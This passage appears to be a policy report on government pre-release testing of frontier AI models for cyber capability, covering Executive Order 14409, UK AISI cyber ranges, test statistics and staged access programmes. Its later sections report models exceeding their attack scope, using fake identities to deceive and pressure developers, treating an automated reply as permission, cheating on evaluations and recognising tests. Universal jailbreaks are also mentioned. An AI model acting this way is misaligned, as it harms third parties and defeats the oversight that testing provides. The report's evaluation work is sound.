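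A test can also miss a danger that its designers did not expect. Cryptography, the subject of the agencies' December statement, may be an example. Finding a weakness in an encryption method is closer to mathematics than to breaking into a computer, so a benchmark of break-in exercises could miss a model that is very good at it. The agencies predicted in the statement that criminals and US adversaries would eventually use the same capabilities, The Paypers reported. Because the NSA's benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it covers cryptography.

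Perplexity, a broader measure, describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. Lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's closest approximation of "model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations to set shared capability thresholds. OpenAI was writing about how far AI should be allowed to surpass people, but a government could use the same measure to select models for review.

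Perplexity might catch a strong general model even if no test existed for the particular danger it posed. But it could easily miss a small model trained specially for hacking, and it would not reflect extra computation at the time of use. Companies would also have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into tokens, since both affect the score.

### What section 3(a) of the order does

The current US rule selects models by measured capability. Section 3(a) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The section assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser,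 the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Department of War.

"Such a determination" literally refers to setting the threshold, but it could also mean deciding whether a given model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official would set the standard and apply it with no outside check.

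Developers can decline to hand over a model, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that they can't avoid the designation. This is true of a model on the market, which the NSA can test like anyone else, but less convincing for an unreleased model. Nguyen points out that only the laboratories can see what such a model can do, so the NSA would ordinarily need the developer's cooperation to run its benchmark.

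The order also has a gap for models that a company never plans to release. The 30 days of government access come before a model's release to partners, which never happens if the model stays inside the company. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, O'Brien recommends that the NSA benchmark powerful internal models whether or not their developers intend to release them.

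Because only cyber ability counts, a model that was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, even if CAISI's voluntary biological tests showed that it gave excellent help with a dangerous virus. Theo Bearman, another researcher at the institute, wanted the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, as well as the ability to speed up AI research without human help. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggested that similar mechanisms could follow for chemical and biological risks. The Congressional Research Service warned more generally that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

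Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relayed American press reports in which people familiar with the matter said the unpublished framework applied only to closed US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. They expected it to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that companies and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

The phrase's meaning matters because the state of the art keeps improving. If the phrase means matching the best models of the day, a model could fall outside review next year even though it was just as good at breaking into a hospital's network as one covered now. That would suit a government that cared only about marginal risk. A fixed level of ability would still cover such models, but more models would need review as the industry improved.

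### The NSA's request for all models

On August 27, 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." This seems hard to reconcile with what the White House posted on the day Trump signed the order: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*).

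The two statements may concern different things. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explained that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba was discussing the agency's efforts to obtain and use AI as well as the new directives, and he did not say that the NSA would put every model through its benchmark. His remark is good evidence that the agency wants broad access but weak evidence that it already has it, since he did not disclose whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

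Under the order, designating a model allows the government to get early access to it. This points to a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants to use new models has a reason to set the threshold low. The order requires restrictions on use as a condition of access but does not specify them.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn those particular tests and their scores become less informative. Scale AI built a chemistry test with the government's testing centre, and the partners kept the test data out of circulation for this reason. Secrecy also helps against developers who try to avoid review by deliberately lowering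 a dangerous model's score to just below the line.

Secrecy also denies information to adversaries. If the hacking exercises were published, adversaries could learn which attacks worry the NSA most and train their own models to do well on the exercises.

Officials also want flexibility. Arguing against regulation in general, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported. The government could change a public threshold quickly too, but with a secret one it could widen or narrow its review without public notice, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) saw as a problem.

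Developers would find a public threshold easier to plan around. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order sets no deadline for telling a company whether its model qualifies, and companies would have little ability to challenge a designation. Predictability matters to customers too. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reported that five Democratic senators warned in August that Chinese models could seem more predictable to deploy if American ones faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions".

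The more serious concern is that the government could treat companies unequally. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBN that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has been in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. None of the sources shows that the NSA has designated a model for this reason. If it did, competitors and the public would have no standard to judge the decision by.

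The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test questions and scoring method, and much weaker for the kinds of ability that trigger review. For example, an adversary would learn little from a published rule that covers models able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. De Mooy points out that US export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered controls, but kept its assessment methods classified.

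### A public screen with a classified test

De Mooy proposes combining a public screen with classified tests. The government would base the screen on computation or capability and update it as the technology changed. A developer could check its own model against the screen to learn whether to expect a review. Officials would then run classified tests on the models that the screen flagged.

A screen set at 10²⁵ operations would catch the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model but miss the 10-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, so compute should not be the only trigger for review. De Mooy also wants officials to look for important changes after training and to consider how the developer plans to release the model. Officials could use existing outside tests for a public capability screen. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) described a "healthy and competitive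 ecosystem" of researchers and benchmarking organisations in the United States.

The screening threshold should probably be fairly low, because a false alarm leads to only one extra test for the developer and the government, while a miss could allow a dangerous model to be released unexamined. But if the threshold is too low, the testers will have more models than they can handle.

Publishing the screen would make the first stage fairer, because officials could not quietly exempt one company or single out another. Companies would still have to trust the NSA at the second stage. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, so they could check the NSA's standards without making them public. The federation accepts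 that this would take more time and resources. The government would still make the final decision.

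## Testing a model before release

Before testing a model, officials agree on terms with its developer, then secure the model and choose which version to examine. They then measure what it can do, try to get past its safeguards and report the results. If the developer changes the model afterwards, officials may have to test it again. Outsiders know far more about British tests than American ones, because UK AISI publishes many of its results. The US testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

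### Agreeing on terms

The voluntary agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 provide for tests before and after a model's release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

NIST announced that the agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about threats. UK AISI similarly argued for state testing in 2024 on the grounds that government evaluators can bring in national security information and expertise that others lack. However, a developer's engineers may not have clearance to see the evidence, which makes it harder for them to fix the problem or dispute the finding.

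NIST gave only a total for CAISI's 40-plus evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were or how many came early enough to affect a release.

Executive Order 14409 adds a separate 30-day arrangement for covered frontier models. Section 3(b)(ii) makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't specify these requirements, and outsiders can't check the framework for details because it hasn't been published.

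The 30 days count back from the model's release "to other trusted partners", not from its public launch. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, the first to receive the model. If a developer released a model directly to the public, the order would provide no obvious date to count back from.

Section 3(b)(ii) also provides only for "access". Both an ordinary user account and a copy of the weights with every safeguard removed would qualify, but testers would learn very different things from each.

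### Securing the model and choosing a version

The developer can keep the model on its own servers and give testers accounts, or it can deliver a copy for them to run on government computers. Using accounts keeps the model's weights safer, but the developer may be able to see the test questions, which is a problem if they are classified. Running a copy lets the government keep its questions private, but it then has to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services that would want to steal them.

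Testers must also decide how much of the model they need to see.

| Level of access | What testers can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, safeguards on | What a customer could get from the model | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How hard it is to defeat the safeguards on the public version |
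| Internals, such as the model's private reasoning and the activity inside its network | Whether the model seems to recognise a test or hold back | Whether the signs mean what they appear to mean |
| Training records | Whether the model practised on similar tests, and which behaviour the developer rewarded | How the model will behave in new situations |

A government that cares about misuse needs to test at least two versions of a model, one with its safeguards on and one with them off. If the model fails every hacking task with its safeguards on, it may be bad at hacking, or a filter may have stopped it. If a version without the filter succeeds, the case for release depends entirely on the filter, and testers should spend most of their remaining time attacking it.

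Testers who know how a product works can also find faults that an outsider would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The access helped CAISI's staff understand the system's architecture, and when they later attacked the released version, they found two new security flaws. At first they thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, and a shorter test might have stopped at that conclusion. After more work, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past the protections about half the time.

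Training records matter because a model can score well on a test as a result of training on similar ones. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, partly to clarify which behavioural tests it had built after training the model. Testers without the developer's records would have to rely on its word about when the tests were built.

### UK AISI's simulated network attack

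The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. UK AISI sorts its tasks into four difficulty levels. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

But these tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many steps across several machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute started with public capture-the-flag challenges, but they were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so it moved to building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

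The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. Its score is the number of steps it completes.

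Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and later put the figure at 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarised the first report. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts about a month after the first Mythos result.

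The test network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the upper end is the rate p at which a model would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

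P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 3 = 0.025, so p ≈ 65%

The lower end is the rate at which it would succeed three times or more only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%.

| Result on The Last Ones | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report: 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later figure: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
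| Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models from these results. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, but if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts at each would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

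Still, one genuine success in ten attempts proves that the model can complete the whole attack under those conditions, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

A model's success at a task shows that it can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. An agency that approved a release because it saw no successes in ten attempts would run a real risk of approving a model that can do the task.

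Counting steps gives more information from each attempt because it distinguishes a model that reaches step 31 from one that stops at step 5. But the steps come in order, so a model that gets stuck on one can't be tested on those after it. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. UK AISI therefore couldn't tell how good the model was at attacking industrial equipment.

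### A harder network

By December the institute had built a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route for an attacker, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

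Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. These samples are hardly larger than the earlier ones, but they are much more informative because the lower ends of the confidence intervals are about 72% and 74%. A dozen attempts are enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails.

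Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the higher price, 40 attempts would cost about $17,000, so a government can afford to run more attempts, at least on this range.

A set-up error seriously qualifies the result because it gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They began as if someone had already broken in, though without any passwords. The institute plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. The simulation also had no human defenders, and the institute had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in it.

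Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quoted Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, as saying the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also pointed out that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both points are fair, but the second probably matters more for a release decision, because attackers can choose the weakest targets.

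### Testing the safeguards

In the cyber tests above, UK AISI measured what models could do with their safeguards off. Its staff also attack the safeguards, often by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many dangerous requests. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

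The increase to several hours is a real improvement because each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice and ban the account. It helps less if one person can spend those hours and then share the method with everyone else. Two months later, UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time human experts need may no longer be a good measure of protection.

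It can also be hard to say when a model ought to refuse. According to FedScoop, Scale AI and the US testing centre developed a chemistry test called DualChem, with 600 questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI tried it on about 30 models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering such a question isn't necessarily a failure, because most people who ask it are chemists doing their jobs. Testers and developers can therefore disagree about how serious the same response is, as happened in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5.

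### Attacks that nobody asked for

Safeguards against malicious users may do little if the model itself goes beyond its instructions. After OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability, it said it needed to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

Before the public release, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond the limits it was given on what it could attack during a security task. The test ran in a simulation with no live systems and with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*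 (2026). During the test, GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities and used them to deceive simulated developers.

Unclear instructions do not seem to fully explain this behavior. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

The model often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers could learn that the model suspected this only by reading its reasoning. If they had seen only its actions, they would have thought it had misunderstood the reply.

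The test can't show how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour, and the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. UK AISI judged that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The comparison with older models is probably more reliable than the 29.2% figure, although a newer model may be better at detecting a simulation.

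### Why results can mislead

A score can understate what a model can do if the testers don't try hard enough. Computation is the easiest part of that effort to measure. UK AISI has found that a larger token budget changes both the score and how fast the best models appear to improve. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend too. For those estimates, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

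Models could do even better with improved software around them or a person steering them. In the Zero Energy test, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be the more common situation.

Cheating can inflate a model's score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read the record of each attempt, alone or with the help of software, before they count it as a success. The cheating still matters, because a model that can find an unintended way through a test may be able to find one through a real system.

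Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In April, UK AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this might behave better during a test than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly to conceal an ability. It might also treat the test as a game and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Because these behaviours could distort results in either direction, testers can't correct for them by adding a margin to the score. In its revised system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI conceded that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

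The most familiar limitation is the use of simulated targets, which leave out defenders but also the forgotten machines and careless users that make real networks easier to enter. Some testers use real software instead. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave models real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. But most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. These results are less impressive than a perfect score on Zero Energy, but the two tests may both be accurate, since misusing the ordinary features of a company network is a different skill from finding a new flaw in well-tested software.

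Tests also become less informative once models get nearly everything right. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had scored close to 100% on UK AISI's narrower cyber tasks, so those tasks can no longer show which of the two is better or measure how much better the next model is.

Finally, the model may change after the test. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and they can alter its safeguards or give it new tools after that. For example, a reviewer of Mythos Preview who had only the April report would have believed that no version could finish Cooling Tower, a belief that was out of date a month later.

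### Reporting and testing again

A useful report would state which version the testers received, what safeguards it had, how many attempts they made, what budget they had, and what went wrong. UK AISI's reports contain most of this. For the classified American tests, section 3(a) of the order provides only that agencies will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

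The timing of test findings matters as well as their detail. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published its findings about unrequested attacks on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card. A private warning could have reached OpenAI earlier, but the published findings came late for outside customers deciding whether to use the model.

A report's credibility also depends on who writes it. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. There is no evidence that anyone altered a result. But the White House also wants to speed up American AI, and without published research to examine, outsiders would struggle to tell whether politics had influenced an evaluation.

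Section 3 of the order doesn't require a developer to resubmit a model after changing it. A sensible rule would require a new test after further training, a substantial change to the safeguards or the addition of powerful tools. The repeat test could be shorter than the original, but ten attempts per version would often be too few to detect a doubling of the success rate. Running 40 attempts at the same time needn't take much longer than running one. Checking their records for cheating and set-up errors does take longer, and it has to fit into the same 30 days if the government is relying on the order.

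### When testing causes harm

To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards and give it the tools a real attacker would have. A test of this kind went wrong at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled and live internet access so the agents could download tools.

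In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

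The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That isn't a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

The agents used internet access that the institute had given them on purpose, and had not broken out of their isolated environment. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what internet use was allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it appear that no legitimate solution existed. The mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

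The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

Other testers have had more serious incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches of real organisations, and OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*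 (2026) reported that a second outside tester had come forward on the same day as UK AISI, and that some of the attempts the two described had compromised other people's systems.

Cutting off internet access is the obvious remedy, but it makes a test less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and both Astra models still solved it, so the loss of realism may be acceptable for this kind of test. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and monitors agents while they work.

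The American guidance of October 16 addresses the same subject and introduces the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that breach the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that testers should restrict agents to an approved list of network connections and restart a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses to the testing centre and the NSA.

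UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It resumed most of its testing only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the institute had tested it in simulation.

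## Choosing who gets access first

A developer can release a model to trusted partners first and then widen access in steps. If the model is good at hacking, the first partners are usually organisations that write or run important software. Criminals and the company that makes a web browser could both use such a model to find a flaw in the browser, but if the company finds it first, it can protect every user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage.

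### How much a head start helps

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. These numbers are invented. If r is the share repaired every 30 days, the number still open after t days is:

flaws open = 1,000 × (1 − r)^(t/30)

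If attackers get an equally good model on the same day as defenders, all 1,000 flaws are still open. A 30-day head start for defenders leaves 500 open, and a 90-day head start leaves 125. These numbers would be very different at other repair rates.

| Share of remaining flaws repaired every 30 days | No head start | 10 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 909 | 750 | 422 |
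| 50% | 1,000 | 794 | 500 | 125 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 630 | 250 | 16 |

Defenders who repair 75% of the remaining flaws every 30 days have fewer flaws left after one month than defenders who repair 25% every 30 days have after three months. Hiring people to write and install patches could therefore help more than a longer delay.

If the developer plans a 90-day head start at the middle repair rate but one partner leaks its access on day 10, attackers would find 794 flaws still open instead of the 125 that would remain on day 90. In a similar case, a Discord group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

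Adding partners makes a leak more likely. If each partner had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in any 30-day period, the chance of at least one leak in that period would be about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200. The extra partners are worth that risk only if they fix enough flaws that would otherwise stay open.

The example treats all flaws as equally serious, although an attacker may need only one to break into a particular network. It also counts a flaw as repaired only once users install the patch, which can be long after the software's maker writes it.

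### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in early April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (updated May 22, 2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

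Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and 75 had been patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes dashboard figures showing that, across all severities, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches.

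These figures don't give a repair rate for the example, because Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently. The company also thought it had failed to count some patches that maintainers released unannounced. It said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies using a public Claude model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

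On June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic chose organisations whose code was so widely relied on that an attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't describe those requirements. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but didn't say whether officials had approved the chosen organisations.

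Anthropic said that before a general release it would have to develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, which no AI developer had yet done. Its condition did not cover how many flaws the partners had repaired. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so the partners had limited time even if Anthropic never released its own.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the partners moved to a successor, Mythos 5, on June 9, shortly before the government made Anthropic suspend access to it. Anthropic plans to hand Glasswing to an independent body that includes public-sector organisations, but has set no date.

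### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government had a much larger part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), ONCD and the White House science office asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Its account of the request relied on one unnamed source, who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand. Fortune (2026) described the aim as keeping advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states.

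On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of about 20 companies. The difference matters because sharing a list doesn't give officials a veto. Axios also reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, which makes it more likely that the government did approve each company.

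In the same post, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release. The framework meant to govern such releases was not due until August.

OpenAI released its GPT‑5.6 models to the public on July 9, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), a secondary account, says the administration cleared the release after more federal testing.

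The preview lasted 13 days, which is very little time to repair software. At the middle repair rate in the example, about 740 of the 1,000 flaws would still be open when it ended. OpenAI also used the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without blocking ordinary work, and 13 days may be enough to find the worst problems with a filter.

### Holding back part of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted its strongest hacking functions. Organisations already in its cyber defence programme, Daybreak, got Astra on September 3, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it would open advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier. Its announcements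 describe no government role in choosing the testers.

All of these customers use the same model, but their accounts have different safeguards. OpenAI's *Daybreak* overview describes three levels. Ordinary customers can use Astra to review and patch code, with standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, goes further and permits work such as developing exploits in authorised tests. In late November, 11 weeks after the launch, only Red customers could use Astra with reduced refusals. OpenAI said it was working on extending this to Blue customers but gave no date.

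According to the overview, applicants describe the defensive work they want to do, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risks and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals applying for Blue must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* adds that OpenAI monitors use and requires legal attestations. It also reports that OpenAI has begun letting some companies build the models into security products for their own clients, which spreads the benefit but puts another company between OpenAI and the user.

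According to the overview, a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a commercial interest in these decisions.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | Early April 2026 | June 26, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Early partners | About 50, then about 200 from June | About 20 | Daybreak organisations; a small group of testers for advanced cyber work |
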